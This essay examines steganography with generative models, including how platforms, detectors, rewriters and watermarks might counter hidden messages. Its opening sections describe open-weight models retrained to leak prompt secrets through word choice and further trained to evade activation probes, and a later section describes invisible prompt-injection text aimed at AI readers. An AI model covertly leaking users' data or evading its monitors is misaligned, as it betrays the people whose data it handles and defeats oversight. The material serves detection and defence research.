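A defender who runs a language model himself can record its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to each word, as well as its text. This is useful if he suspects that someone has tampered with the model. *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space* (Westphal, Navaie and Rosas, 2026) studies an attacker who retrains an open-weight model to leak secrets from its prompts. A company then runs the model on its own computers, believing that this keeps its data private, and publishes some of the output. The attacker reads the secrets from the published text.

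TrojanStego, an earlier version of this attack, was easy to decode. It converted the secret to bits with a standard text encoding and hid one bit in each token, according to whether the token's number in the vocabulary was odd or even. Westphal and colleagues showed that ordinary classifiers could learn both rules perfectly from examples, without the key. Their own version uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary and is much harder to decode from outside.

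Comparing the retrained model's output with the original model's is also of limited use, because innocent retraining changes a model's probabilities too. Most of the tampered models, which hid one bit per token, stayed within the range that heavy innocent retraining produces. Westphal and colleagues also argue that a model could hide ten bits per token with only about 0.04 bits of divergence, but their example understates the divergence. It divides the vocabulary into 1,024 groups and assumes that the best word in the required group is always the model's second choice. With that many groups, this would happen only about once in a thousand words, and the model would usually have to pick a far less likely word.

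Westphal and colleagues' detector is a probe, a simple statistical formula fitted to predict the secret from the model's activations. The defender puts known secrets into test prompts and fits one probe to the suspect model and another to the original. If the secret is much easier to recover from the suspect model, the retraining has probably taught the model to carry it through to the output. They tested the detector on versions of Llama and Ministral with 8 billion parameters, using 1,000 secrets and prompts unlike those in the models' training.

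If the defender knew how the attacker assigned bits to tokens, probes on the last layer recovered 95% to 100% of the bits from most tampered models and around 60% from the originals. A different probe, which tried to recover the secret itself, did not need that knowledge and also separated tampered models from the originals. In a control experiment, Westphal and colleagues scrambled the payload so that nobody could decode the secret from the text. The probe for the secret still worked, except on a fully retrained Ministral model, but probes for individual bits worked in only three of the eight control cases.

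An attacker who expects probes can train against them. Westphal, Douglas and colleagues (2026), in *Now You (Still) See Me*, tampered with five open-weight models of 8 to 14 billion parameters and tried two kinds of probe on each, a linear formula and a small neural network. Each kind missed one model, but between them they caught all five. After further training to defeat linear probes, neither kind caught any of the models. The models still transmitted 58% to 79% of secrets without error, and their average scores on ordinary ability tests were about 1 to 8 points lower than the original models' scores.

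Westphal, Douglas and colleagues then changed the test prompts. When prompts are worded freely, a model can mix the secret with incidental details of phrasing, so a probe cannot isolate either one. The new prompts all used one sentence pattern and differed only in topic. On these prompts, both probes again caught all five evasive models. Nobody knows whether an attacker could train a model to evade the probes on these prompts too.

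Both sets of experiments assume a defender who has the suspect model's files, the unmodified original and the ability to run thousands of prompts with known secrets. *Now You (Still) See Me* also sets its threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate on the original models, so the rate for innocently retrained models could be higher. Because a probe needs access to the model, it cannot help a website that receives only a review generated on a stranger's laptop. With the distribution-preserving schemes, a probe would find nothing even with access to the laptop, because the sender uses an ordinary, unmodified model and hides the message in the choice of words.

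### What a score of 50% proves

When a detector does no better than guessing, the stegotexts may be impossible to distinguish from clean ones, or the detector may be bad. Rotated range coding and SparSamp are mathematically proven to keep the model's probabilities the same, so the experiment mainly checks that the software works as the proof assumes. RTMStega has no such proof, so the experiment is most of the evidence for its security.

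The range-coding experiment is weak even as a check on software. Yan and Murawaki trained their detectors for 20 passes through the training texts, in batches of 2,048. With a few thousand training texts, that means about 40 to 60 adjustments to the detector, and training took about five minutes. Bai and colleagues used batches of four, so a single pass through 10,000 texts would have made 2,500 adjustments. Yan and Murawaki also tried their detectors on only two schemes, and in theory a detector should score 50% on both. They didn't test a scheme known to leave traces, such as Huffman coding, so nobody can tell whether these detectors would have caught anything.

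The age of the test collections is another problem. Of the 60 detection methods that Yan and colleagues reviewed, 46 used a set of tweets published in 2009, 43 used film reviews published in 2011 and 31 used a set of American news articles from 2017. Yan and colleagues call these collections "not modern" but note that the field has no other widely shared benchmarks. All three predate the common use of chatbots, so they contain none of the AI-assisted writing that an observer would now have to treat as innocent.

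The texts are also short. In Bai's experiment, tweets averaged about 11 tokens and news sentences 23. A scheme that leaves a faint trace in every word might go unnoticed in a tweet but be obvious in a long article, so a score of 50% on tweets is little evidence of how well a detector would do on longer texts.

A detector can become less accurate when the topic or hiding method differs from those in its training data. Bai and colleagues point out that the older neural detectors depend heavily on training texts that resemble the texts they will later judge, and that such training texts are hard to get in practice. The image detector StegNet had the same weakness. An observer rarely knows which model, prompt or scheme a sender uses. Researchers usually train laboratory detectors on examples that closely match the test material, so good results tend to overstate what an observer could do. A detector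 that fails in the laboratory may only have had too little training.

A sender can also use a detector to train the model that hides the message. In *TI-StegoAlign*, Zhou, Xue and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to prefer stegotexts that read well, decoded correctly and were harder to recognise with a BERT-based detector. They report a 6.3% relative improvement over the best earlier method at avoiding detection. The gain is modest, but it means a good score against a familiar detector may show only that the scheme suits that detector.

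### Finding ten messages in a million

Suppose that a platform handles a million messages, ten of which are stegotexts. Its detector catches 90% of stegotexts and wrongly flags 1% of innocent messages, which is far better than any same-model result in the table above. The detector will catch nine of the ten stegotexts, but it will also flag about 10,000 innocent messages, so only about one in 1,100 flagged messages will be a stegotext.

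The same detector looks excellent in a laboratory, where half the texts are stegotexts:

| Stegotexts per million messages | Stegotexts caught | Innocent messages flagged | Share of flagged messages that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 (a typical benchmark) | 450,000 | 5,000 | 98.9% |
| 10,000 (perhaps a group already under suspicion) | 9,000 | 9,900 | 47.6% |
| 10 | 9 | 10,000 | 0.09% |

Accuracy is a useless measure here, because a program that never flagged anything would be right 99.999% of the time, while this detector is right only 99% of the time. Yan and colleagues note that the field's four usual measures, including accuracy, suit samples with about as many stegotexts as clean texts. *Exploiting Language Model for Efficient Linguistic Steganalysis* (2021) described itself as the first to offer a solution for the realistic case, in which clean texts outnumber stegotexts.

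The platform would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 111,000 for half the messages it flags to actually contain hidden text. Current experiments are far too small to show that a detector is that good. If a detector makes no false alarms on 1,000 clean texts, its true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.3%, or 3,000 false alarms in a million messages.

Doctors deal with a similar problem by following a cheap screening test with a more reliable one, but a platform has no second test. Without the key, a human reviewer can't decode a flagged message to confirm that it hides anything, and the three people in Yan and Murawaki's experiment guessed no better than chance. Reading the 10,009 messages at five minutes each would take one person over 800 hours.

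Adding detectors would help if their mistakes were independent. With the same error rates, a second would leave about eight real messages and 100 false alarms, and a third would leave about seven real messages and one false alarm. In practice, a message with unusual wording is likely to set off all three, because they all analyze the same words.

Several messages from the same account provide more independent evidence than one, because small distortions add up across posts. A distribution-preserving scheme produces no such distortions if the sender uses it correctly.

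## Evidence that people do this

Readers can't find the message in a well-made stegotext by reading it, so evidence that people send stegotexts has to come from other sources. Court papers sometimes describe how a defendant communicated, security firms publish accounts of break-ins, and the large AI companies report on how criminals and governments misuse their models. These sources describe three practices that are easy to confuse, and only one is steganography with a generative model.

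### Three practices that sound alike

A person can have a model write a review or draw a picture that carries a message for someone with the key. Norelli and Bronstein's boar recipe is an example. All the methods described so far are meant for this use.

A person can also use an AI company's servers to store or pass on encrypted messages, much as they might use a file-sharing site. The messages don't look like ordinary writing, and no model has to run.

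Finally, a person can hide instructions in a web page, for example as white letters on a white background, in the hope that a model reading the page will follow them. Planting instructions for a model is called prompt injection, whether or not people can see the text. Dekens (2026), in *When the Source Attacks Back*, warns investigators who work from public sources that prompt injection threatens their AI tools. Nobody needs a key to read the hidden text, because the attacker wants any model that opens the page to obey it. A suspicious person can find it in the page's source code.

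| Practice | Where the message is | Who or what receives it | What the AI model does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message hidden in generated content | In the choice of words, or in a picture's starting noise | A person with the key | Produces the content |
| AI service used as a relay | In encrypted data on the company's servers | The intruder, or software the intruder controls | Nothing |
| Invisible text aimed at a model | In characters that people overlook | The model | Reads the text |

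A defence against one of these practices usually doesn't work against the others. For example, software that searches for invisible characters can expose planted instructions and some of the older formatting tricks, but it won't detect a message hidden in the visible words of a review.

### Pictures sent by spies and by an engineer

People were hiding messages in digital pictures long before generative AI, and two American prosecutions show in detail how some of them did it and how investigators found out.

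In June 2010 the FBI arrested ten people it accused of working secretly for Russia. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Ten Alleged Secret Agents Arrested in the United States*, prosecutors charged them and an eleventh person, who was still at large, with conspiring to act as unlawful agents of a foreign government. In *Sealed Complaint*, the FBI agent Maria Ricci (2010) alleged that Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, had given some of them software, not available for sale, that put encrypted data into pictures on public websites and extracted it.

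In July 2005 FBI agents secretly searched a couple's apartment in Hoboken, New Jersey, and photographed a note with a string of 27 characters on it. The string was the password for an SVR program on disks that the agents copied during the search. They also copied the computer's hard drive, which held an address book with links to websites. Agents followed the links, downloaded pictures that looked "wholly unremarkable to the naked eye", and ran them through the program, which extracted well over 100 readable text files.

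The evidence against a second couple, in Boston, came from hidden microphones and from deleted drafts that technicians recovered from disks. In one recording, the woman asked whether she could attach two files containing messages, and then mentioned four pictures. A complaint contains only allegations, but all ten people pleaded guilty to the conspiracy charge the following month, so no jury weighed the evidence about the pictures.

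The other case did go to trial. Xiaoqing Zheng was an engineer at General Electric's power division in Schenectady, New York, and had businesses in China that developed similar turbine seals. The appeals judge William Nardini (2024), in *United States v. Zheng*, describes three emails that Zheng sent from his work address to his personal one:

| Date | Picture | What was hidden in it |
|---|---|---|
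| June 2017 | Bamboo shoots | Three files with drawings of gas-turbine blades |
| October 2017 | Two pictures of "something mechanical" | Designs for parts of combustion chambers |
| July 2018 | A sunrise, with the subject line "nice view" | 40 files on the design and testing of carbon seals |

Zheng, an engineer, allegedly hid stolen files in a picture of a sunset, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *New York Man Charged With Theft of Trade Secrets*. Code and Dagger's *Engineer Allegedly Hid Stolen Files in Sunset Photo* reports that he added the words "Happy Fourth of July" to the picture and that the whole process took him less than ten minutes. JD Supra's *Trade Secrets and Theft by Steganography* quotes the indictment as saying that anyone doing routine email monitoring would have seen only a photograph.

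The investigation began with a talk Zheng had given on turbines at a Chinese university, not with any of these pictures. The FBI's Cincinnati office learned of the talk in November 2017 while working on something else, and alerted General Electric. The company's director of cyber security then found more than 400 encrypted files on Zheng's computer. He had never seen an employee encrypt files there before. In June 2018 the company installed software that recorded Zheng's screen whenever he used the encryption program, and about three weeks later the software recorded him making the sunrise picture.

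In March 2022 the jury convicted Zheng of conspiracy to commit economic espionage, acquitted him on four other counts and could not agree on seven more. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former GE Power Engineer Sentenced for Conspiracy to Commit Economic Espionage*, the judge sentenced him to 24 months in prison and fined him $7,500. The probation office had listed steganography among the "sophisticated means" that justified a longer sentence.

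In both cases, investigators suspected the person before they found the pictures. The FBI needed the SVR's program to read the messages, and General Electric needed a recording of Zheng's screen. These cases therefore provide little evidence of how well statistical detectors work. They do show that a sender can fail for reasons unrelated to how well the message is hidden, such as writing down a password on paper.

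A generative model would not have helped these senders much, because an altered photograph was easier to make and could hold more. One of the Boston drafts lists the couple's expenses, and the part that Ricci quotes is about 350 characters long. Without compression, hiding that part would take two of Bauer's generated pictures or six hotel reviews. Zheng's 40 engineering files would almost certainly not have fitted into a generated picture, since the highest-capacity method described earlier holds only about 57 kilobytes.

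### An AI service as a relay

In July 2025, Microsoft's incident response team was investigating a break-in at an unnamed organisation. The intruders had been inside the network for several months, apparently to spy. The team found a malicious program, which it named SesameOp and described publicly that November. The program received its commands through OpenAI's Assistants API, a service that software developers used to build AI assistants.

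The intruders left encrypted commands in an OpenAI account, where the program collected them and left encrypted results. They used the service's built-in message storage and did not break into OpenAI or exploit a flaw in its software. Microsoft and OpenAI investigated the account together and found that it had made only limited API calls and had not used any of OpenAI's models. OpenAI disabled the account.

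The intruders were hiding the traffic from the victim's security staff, who could see that a computer was connecting to OpenAI but had little reason to find that strange in 2025. Anyone at OpenAI who opened one of the messages would have seen scrambled characters rather than an innocent-looking note, so this was not steganography in the sense used here. A company that approves connections by destination alone will treat an intruder's messages the same way as a programmer's experiments.

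The destination is therefore weak evidence that a connection is harmless, and it helps to know which program made the connection. Microsoft published a search that lists every program on a company's computers that contacts OpenAI, along with the number of days each one did so. A chatbot app would be expected on that list, but a programming utility with no AI features would not. The AI company's filters on what people ask a model and what it answers can't catch this kind of connection, because nobody is using the model.

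Criminals have also exploited trust in AI companies' websites without using hidden messages. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a campaign that began in December 2025, in which attackers got chatbots to write what looked like help with a common computer problem but included a harmful command. They published the conversations through the chatbots' sharing feature and bought advertisements to lead people to them. The victims landed on the real website of a well-known AI company and followed the instructions. Google said it had not seen this abuse of the sharing feature before.

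### No confirmed case so far

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of anyone outside research using a generative model to hide a message in text or a picture. There could be a case in a police file or the records of an unnoticed trial, but the kinds of sources most likely to report one describe other things.

Google's February 2026 report describes how criminals and groups linked to the governments of China, Iran, North Korea and Russia used its Gemini models to research targets, write convincing emails, translate, produce propaganda and fix code. It includes no case of a message hidden in generated content. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) lists the report's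 seven subjects: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, conventional weapons, biological misuse, fraud, and the copying of Anthropic's models. Hidden messaging is not one of them, although a case could in principle come under cyber operations or surveillance.

Criminals seem to want AI mostly for work they already do. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes groups that used it to make their existing methods faster and less prone to error, including a scam network apparently based in Cambodia. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes fraudsters who used ChatGPT to make their messages sound more engaging and less foreign. Some targeted American men in their forties with medical jobs by replying to their posts about golf. This may be changing, because by May 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group was describing a move towards "industrial-scale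 application" of generative models by attackers.

These reports would probably miss most senders anyway, because an AI company can see only what happens on its own service, and a sender will normally run an open-weight model on a private computer. Anthropic based one study on 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and a sender with an open-weight model would not have needed an account. But if someone asked a commercial chatbot to hide a message, for instance in the first letters of its sentences, the request would be in the company's logs. The lack of such cases in the threat reports is therefore stronger evidence that people don't use this crude method than that they don't use better ones.

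### Rare or undetected?

The lack of public cases is weaker evidence that hardly anyone does this if senders are unlikely to be exposed. The table shows how many senders there could be while still leaving a 5% chance that no case had become public, assuming that whether one sender is exposed doesn't affect whether others are.

| Chance that a given sender is publicly exposed | Number of senders |
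|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | About 28 |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | About 300,000 |

Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth, and different senders probably belong in different rows. Police routinely copy the phones and computers of people they arrest. Software for hiding messages can expose a sender if police find it on a disk, as happened in New Jersey, however good the stegotexts are. If hidden messages in AI text were common among people whom the police investigate, a case would probably have surfaced by now. The lack of cases is almost no evidence of how common such messages are among people whom nobody suspects.

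Cases also take a long time to become public. The FBI had the SVR's password in 2005 but revealed it only in 2010. Zheng sent the bamboo picture about 14 months before his arrest. The distribution-preserving methods date only from 2023, so someone who adopted them immediately might not have appeared in court yet.

The opposite conclusion, that people must be doing this undetected, has a worse record. Before and after the September 11 attacks in 2001, the media reported rumours that al-Qaida was hiding messages in pornographic pictures. Nearly a decade later, Gizmodo could find no sign that anyone had confirmed them. When the FBI announced the Russian arrests, the computer scientist Steven Bellovin wrote in *A real case of malicious steganography in the wild?* (2010) that the press had for years carried "unverifiable statements" about hostile groups using steganography, and that there might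 now be a real incident.

The argument also has a logical flaw. If hidden messages are impossible to detect, nobody will find any whether they are common or nonexistent, so the lack of detections isn't evidence either way. Someone who believes that the practice is common needs other evidence, such as an informer's account, a seized computer or strong sales of the software.

Widespread use of hidden messages in AI-generated text and images seems unlikely, because the field still lacks ready-to-use software, decoding fails easily, and most criminals have simpler ways to communicate. A few careful senders could easily exist without anyone knowing. The most plausible sender is an intelligence service, since Russia's SVR was already supplying its agents with special software in 2005 and could train them to use it.

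### Why not use an encrypted messenger?

For most people who want privacy, an encrypted messenger is better than hidden messages in almost every way. It carries long messages, photographs and files, whereas a hotel review can hide only a short note. It works between different kinds of phone and despite network errors. Its users also don't have to agree in advance on a model, a prompt and sampling settings.

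A messaging app does not hide that someone is using it, and its operator may know who is writing to whom. A stegotext on a public website can avoid linking the sender to the recipient in this way. The SVR's pictures were on pages that anyone could visit, so an agent who looked at one was doing something a stranger might also do. The FBI found the pages only because it had the agent's address book.

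In both prosecutions, people used steganography on a connection that somebody might be monitoring, and they used other methods as well. Zheng and his nephew in China discussed business on the messaging app WeChat. Zheng also sent the nephew some of the stolen files as attachments from his personal email account, then told him on WeChat to delete everything after downloading it. The emails in which he is known to have hidden files in pictures all came from his General Electric account, which his employer could inspect. The Russian agents also received coded bursts of shortwave radio and handed over money in person.

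At General Electric, encryption alone would have been a poor choice, because it was so unusual there that it drew attention. According to the complaint quoted by Code and Dagger, Zheng's encryption and steganography were both "uncommon" and had no apparent purpose except to hide his actions from his employer. Anyone caught with steganography software faces the same problem, because it is harder to explain than a messaging app, which people can say everybody has.

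### Where encryption is blocked or suspicious

People have the strongest reason to hide messages in countries where encrypted messages are blocked or where sending one can lead to a police visit. Gabriel Kaptchuk and colleagues designed Meteor for people living under this kind of censorship. A message that looks like small talk has some chance of passing a filter that blocks all unreadable text.

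Schroeder de Witt described to Scientific American how a dissident or human rights activist might use the coupling method. A plug-in for an app such as WhatsApp or Signal would encode the secret and produce a harmless-looking text to send. The cover could also be a picture or a voicemail in an artificial voice. He estimated that 30 seconds of generated voicemail could hide about 225 kilobytes, enough for a photograph or a long document. Hiding the same amount in text would take roughly 680,000 tokens at the rate SparSamp achieved with Llama-3.

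A government that bans encrypted channels may well block WhatsApp and Signal too, so the plug-in would have to work with whatever apps remain. Phone networks and messaging apps also often compress sound, which could destroy a message hidden in a voicemail.

The dissident also needs AI-written text to be common enough that nobody remarks on it. Such text may be less common where the state restricts foreign chatbots. According to Google's February report, people under national censorship often reach AI models through two open-source programs, One API and New API, and attackers regularly exploit badly secured copies to steal the access keys. An open-weight model avoids this risk because it runs offline, but its style may stand out.

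A censor also needs much less certainty than a court. If the authorities are willing to question a thousand innocent people to find one sender, a detector with a very high rate of false alarms may still be useful to them.

There is no more public evidence of dissidents using generative steganography than of criminals using it, and a dissident who used it successfully would have good reason to keep quiet. The two groups would use the same software, and an observer can't tell from a stegotext which of them sent it. "Criminals will be using it," Jessica Fridrich told Scientific American, "but it can also be used for good." A dissident who waits until the government has blocked encrypted messages may have to meet the receiver in person to agree on a key.

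## What platforms can do besides detection

A company that can't tell which texts contain hidden messages can still make such messages harder to send. It can refuse to generate texts that contain them, alter everything that passes through its systems, or mark what its own models write. Which of these it can do depends on its position between the sender and the receiver.

### Who can see what

The company that runs a chatbot sees both the prompt and the answer, and knows which account made the request. If a customer asks for a hotel review whose sentences begin with the letters of a secret message, the company can refuse or close the account. It also controls the random draw that selects each word, so customers cannot use a distribution-preserving scheme through a service that returns only the finished text.

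A customer could instead request many drafts of the same review and post one that happens to decode to the intended message under a secret key. But each extra bit in the message doubles the average number of drafts needed. Eight bits, enough for one character, take about 256 drafts, and 20 bits take about a million, which the company would probably notice.

When a company publishes a model's files, it can't monitor the copies that people run themselves. Meta, for example, doesn't receive the prompts or outputs from a copy of Llama on someone's laptop, and it can't recall the copies that people already have.

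A social network can see only the finished text, the account that posted it, the time and the account's contacts. An employer can see much the same on its own network, but it also owns the computers, so it can record what employees do on them. General Electric learned what Zheng was hiding by recording his screen while he hid it.

| Party | Prompt | Finished text | Accounts, timing and contacts |
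|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot company, on its own service | Yes | Yes | Its own customers only |
| Publisher of an open-weight model | No | No | No |
| Social network or review site | No | Yes | Yes |
| Employer, on its own network | Only if it monitors the computer | Yes, unless encrypted | Yes |
| Operator of an end-to-end encrypted messenger | No | No | Often |

The chatbot company usually doesn't know where its customers post their texts, and the review site doesn't know what prompt produced a review. Combining their records would reveal more about the people sending hidden messages, but also about users who aren't.

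Contacts are most useful when two people write to each other directly. On a public review site, hundreds of strangers may read the same page, and the receiver doesn't need to log in. The site can still limit how much each account posts. SparSamp could hide about 66 characters in a 200-token review, so allowing one review a week would limit each account to about 66 hidden characters a week and inconvenience few real guests, but a sender with ten accounts could send ten times as much.

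### Altering messages without judging them

An active observer, like the postal censor who reworded telegrams, can alter messages without knowing which of them hide something. Proofs that a hidden message is undetectable don't guarantee that it will survive these changes.

The idea is well established in network security. In 2002, Gina Fisk and colleagues proposed standardising the features of internet packets that a sender could use for signalling (cited in Dimgba and Williams, 2026, *STEGOGUARD-LM*). Users never see those features, so they lose nothing from the change. Pictures are nearly as easy to alter, and Facebook's routine compression already destroys some hidden messages.

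Invisible characters are the equivalent in text. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, includes some characters that take up no space. In one method that Dimgba and Williams tested, one of these characters stood for 0, another stood for 1, and two more marked the beginning and end of the message. Software can delete these characters almost instantly, and a reader of English sees no difference. The filter in the experiment destroyed every message hidden this way.

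However, a careless filter would damage text in other languages and some emoji. Persian spelling uses the character that stood for 1, and a related character joins several emoji into a single picture of a family. Dimgba and Williams recommend testing any such filter on multilingual text before using it.

To disrupt a message hidden in the choice of words, a platform has to replace words that the author chose, because there is nothing superfluous to delete. Replacing one word near the start may be enough to ruin the message. Sliding windows help a message survive edits, but they also leave traces that a detector can find. Even light alteration can therefore make a sender choose between a message that survives and one that leaves no trace.

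A sender can also hide the message in the content instead of the wording. For example, a hotel review could mention five of ten possible features, with the secret determining which five and in what order. There are 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 × 6 = 30,240 ways to do this, which gives just under 15 bits. The message survives if a rewriter keeps the facts in their original order, so rewriting that preserves meaning can't close this channel. It does leave the sender with very little capacity. An uncompressed 100-character note is 800 bits and would take 54 such reviews, against two with SparSamp.

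### A test of rewriting

In November 2026, Dimgba and Williams published an experiment on what happens when a detector decides which texts to rewrite. They used two open-weight models with about 7 billion parameters each, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, to write 160 ordinary answers to prompts on ten topics. Half the answers were about 64 tokens long and half about 256. They then tried to hide a message in each answer in three different ways:

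- **Ranks:** A secret key divided the eight likeliest words at each point into two groups, and the message determined which group the model used. Every token carried one bit.
- **Synonyms:** The sender swapped a few words in the finished answer. Each answer carried between one and four bits.
- **Invisible characters:** The sender inserted eight bits before the final punctuation mark.

The synonym method failed on 52 answers because they contained no word that the sender could safely swap. All three methods worked on 104 answers, which became the main test set.

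The defence had a detector and a rewriter. The detector relied mainly on the probabilities two other language models assigned to the text. The rewriter was a 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma, prompted to change the wording and sentence structure but keep the meaning and facts. A separate filter deleted invisible characters regardless of the detector's result. Dimgba and Williams tried the detector at a cautious setting, which aimed to flag only 1% of clean answers, and at a more sensitive one. They counted a message as stopped if the receiver could no longer recover all of it.

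| Which texts the defence rewrote | Rank messages stopped | Synonym messages stopped | Invisible-character messages stopped | Clean answers altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 104 of 104 | 103 of 104 | 104 of 104 | 104 of 104 |
| Those flagged at the sensitive setting | 104 of 104 | 72 of 104 | 104 of 104 | 35 of 104 |
| Those flagged at the cautious setting | 51 of 104 | 1 of 104 | 104 of 104 | 1 of 104 |

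The rewriter worked almost perfectly whenever the detector triggered it. But at the cautious setting, a better rewriter wouldn't have helped with messages hidden by swapping synonyms, because the detector missed nearly all of them. Swapping a few words barely changed how probable the text looked.

However, the missed messages carried only one to four bits each, so a 16-character message would need between 32 and 128 answers. The cautious setting is therefore a tolerable defence against someone leaking a document, but a poor one when the message is just a yes or a no.

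The sensitive setting stopped more hidden messages but altered a third of the clean answers. Dimgba and Williams chose it to balance misses against false alarms on data in which three quarters of the texts contained a hidden message. On the platform with a million messages and ten stegotexts, it would rewrite about 337,000 clean messages.

A distribution-preserving scheme, which Dimgba and Williams didn't test, would probably make the detector useless. If stegotexts look exactly like the model's clean answers, the detector flags both at the same rate, which was about 1% at the cautious setting and 34% at the sensitive one. The platform could do equally well by rewriting randomly chosen texts.

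Dimgba and Williams did test a sender who adapts. In a simulation with 48 of the answers, the sender tried four times to send a message, learned each time whether it had arrived, and switched between ranks and synonyms after a failure. The defence used the sensitive setting. The number of bits arriving per round rose from 10 to 19, while it stayed at 10 for a sender who never changed anything. Only six answers accounted for the difference, and it wasn't statistically significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons. Varying the rewriter's wording at random brought no clear benefit either.

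Dimgba and Williams list several other limits. The 104 answers are those on which all three methods worked, so they don't represent real traffic. Nobody checked whether the stegotexts looked natural to people, and clumsy wording may have made some of them easier to detect. The detector in the adaptive simulation had been trained on most of the same answers.

A message that doesn't arrive whole may still leak information, or it might survive with a different code. Rank messages showed little sign of a leak. After ordinary rewriting, the receiver recovered only a small fraction of the bits, and 49.6% of those were correct, about what guessing would give.

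### Watermarks from the model's provider

A chatbot company can also mark its text as the model writes it. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes a version of SynthID-Text, a method Google DeepMind published in 2024. When several words would fit equally well, software normally picks one using a random number. With the watermark, the choice depends instead on a secret key and the few preceding words. Readers notice nothing, but someone with the key can check whether the words match the choices it would have produced.

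The watermark uses a technique close to the one behind most of the hidden-message schemes, which also replace the random numbers with something that looks random. But the watermark's numbers come from the key and the preceding words, and contain no message from the user. A match indicates that Claude probably chose the words, but not whether the user hid anything in them.

A mark of this kind can survive edits that destroy a hidden message. As a simplified example, suppose a text has 100 choices between two equally good words, and the key picks one word each time. Unmarked text matches the key about 50 times, give or take 5, and marked text matches it 100 times. If later edits spoil 30 of the choices, about 15 of those will still match by luck, so about 85 will match in total, which is far too many to be a coincidence. A 100-bit message hidden in the same choices would have about 15 errors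 after those edits. Without an error-correcting code, it would arrive intact about once in a billion attempts.

Anthropic expects light editing to leave some of the watermark in place and a complete rewrite to remove it. The mark is weaker where the model has little choice, as in short passages, computer code or facts with only one right wording. If Claude only corrects the grammar of a person's essay, too few words may be Claude's for the mark to be detectable. If Claude translates the essay, it chooses every word and the whole text carries the mark. A detected mark therefore doesn't show whether Claude wrote the text or heavily edited it.

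The watermark doesn't identify the user, unlike the spacing in the story about Margaret Thatcher's word processors. If the police found Claude's mark in a suspicious review, they couldn't use it to find the account that requested the review.

Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists 19 models that support the watermark, including several released before the EU's rules took effect in August 2026. The watermark applies worldwide, including when customers use Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Pictures and some other files carry a signed note in their metadata instead. Anyone can check this note with a free tool, but a screenshot doesn't keep it.

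Far fewer people can check text. Anthropic offers its text detector as a private preview to organisations such as regulators, police forces, fact-checkers, researchers and schools, and to some companies that have to check their own Claude output. An ordinary review site doesn't obviously belong to either group. Stellman (2026) explains in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* that AI companies tightly control their detectors and keys. Someone with unlimited access to a detector could keep editing a text until the mark disappeared.

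Watermarks might still make some senders more conspicuous. If nearly every commercial chatbot marks its text, a review that is plainly machine-written but has no mark may well come from an open-weight model, the kind most senders would use. But a site would need access to each company's detector to confirm that a review has no mark. The mark may also be missing for an innocent reason, such as that the text was paraphrased, that it is very short, or that the author simply prefers open-weight models.

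Watermarks also complicate rewriting. If a platform used Claude to rewrite everyone's posts, Claude would choose most of the words, so the posts would carry its watermark. A detector would then report Claude's involvement even in a post that a person had originally written without help.

### Whether a watermark disturbs a hidden message

Neither of Anthropic's pages reports a test of this question, so the answer has to be inferred from how the techniques work. A watermark and a hidden message would compete if both had to use the same word choice. In the coupling example, the choice between "friendly" and "helpful" has 0.971 bits of entropy. If a sender uses all of it for a message, the watermark's key can't affect which word is chosen.

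A hidden message and a watermark will seldom interfere with each other. Someone who uses a distribution-preserving scheme runs an open-weight model on a private computer, so the text has no Anthropic watermark. Someone who asks a commercial chatbot to begin its sentences with certain letters restricts only a few words, which leaves the rest available for the watermark. If the sender swaps synonyms after the chatbot has finished, this weakens the watermark slightly and leaves the message intact.

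A watermark and a hidden message would compete if the sender were the chatbot company itself, as in Norelli and Bronstein's example of a chatbot with hidden answers. To watermark those answers too, the company would have to divide the available word choices between the watermark and the hidden message.

### Licences and marking duties

Some licences for open-weight models forbid users to pass off the output as human writing. Meta's acceptable use policy for Llama contains such a rule, but the Apache 2.0 licence, which covers the Qwen and Mistral models in the rewriting experiment, does not. The rule gives Meta grounds to act against someone who breaks it, though Meta would first have to find out, and it can't see what people do with their own copies. A sender can also obey the rule and still hide a message, since a review labelled "written with AI" can hide as much as one without the label.

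The EU's rules on marking AI output have the same limitation, because they apply to companies, and someone who runs an open-weight model at home can leave the watermark out. Since 2 August 2026, companies that offer generative AI in the EU have had to mark its output in a machine-readable form, with a transition period for older systems. According to Anthropic, about 190 organisations have signed the code of practice that sets out how to do this.

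People who publish AI-written text have a narrower duty to disclose it. According to *Anthropic Is Now Watermarking Claude's Text*, a note by the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, this duty generally covers only published text that informs the public on certain topics of public interest. It does not apply if someone with legal responsibility for the publication has genuinely reviewed the text and documented the review. The duty probably wouldn't cover a hotel review or a private message.

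### Message scanning in the European Union

The most developed attempt to write rules for checking private messages on this scale is the EU's, which is disputed and concerns child sexual abuse rather than steganography. The European Parliament's *Temporary derogation from the ePrivacy directive* (2026) lets email and messaging companies voluntarily search their services for child sexual abuse material. To find known images and videos, they compare a digital fingerprint of each file with a database of confirmed material. For text, they can use software that looks for signs of an adult approaching a child.

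An earlier version of these rules lapsed on 3 April 2026. CADE's *Council of the EU approves interim rules to resume voluntary detection* (2026) reports that the Council, which represents the member states, approved a replacement on 23 July. The new rules apply until 3 April 2028 and exclude end-to-end encrypted messages.

The interim rules give companies no basis for a general search for hidden messages. According to the law's explanatory recitals, software should systematically scan text only for signs of child sexual abuse and should not be able to work out the substance of a conversation. The rules let companies detect, report and remove abuse material but do not provide for rewriting what people send.

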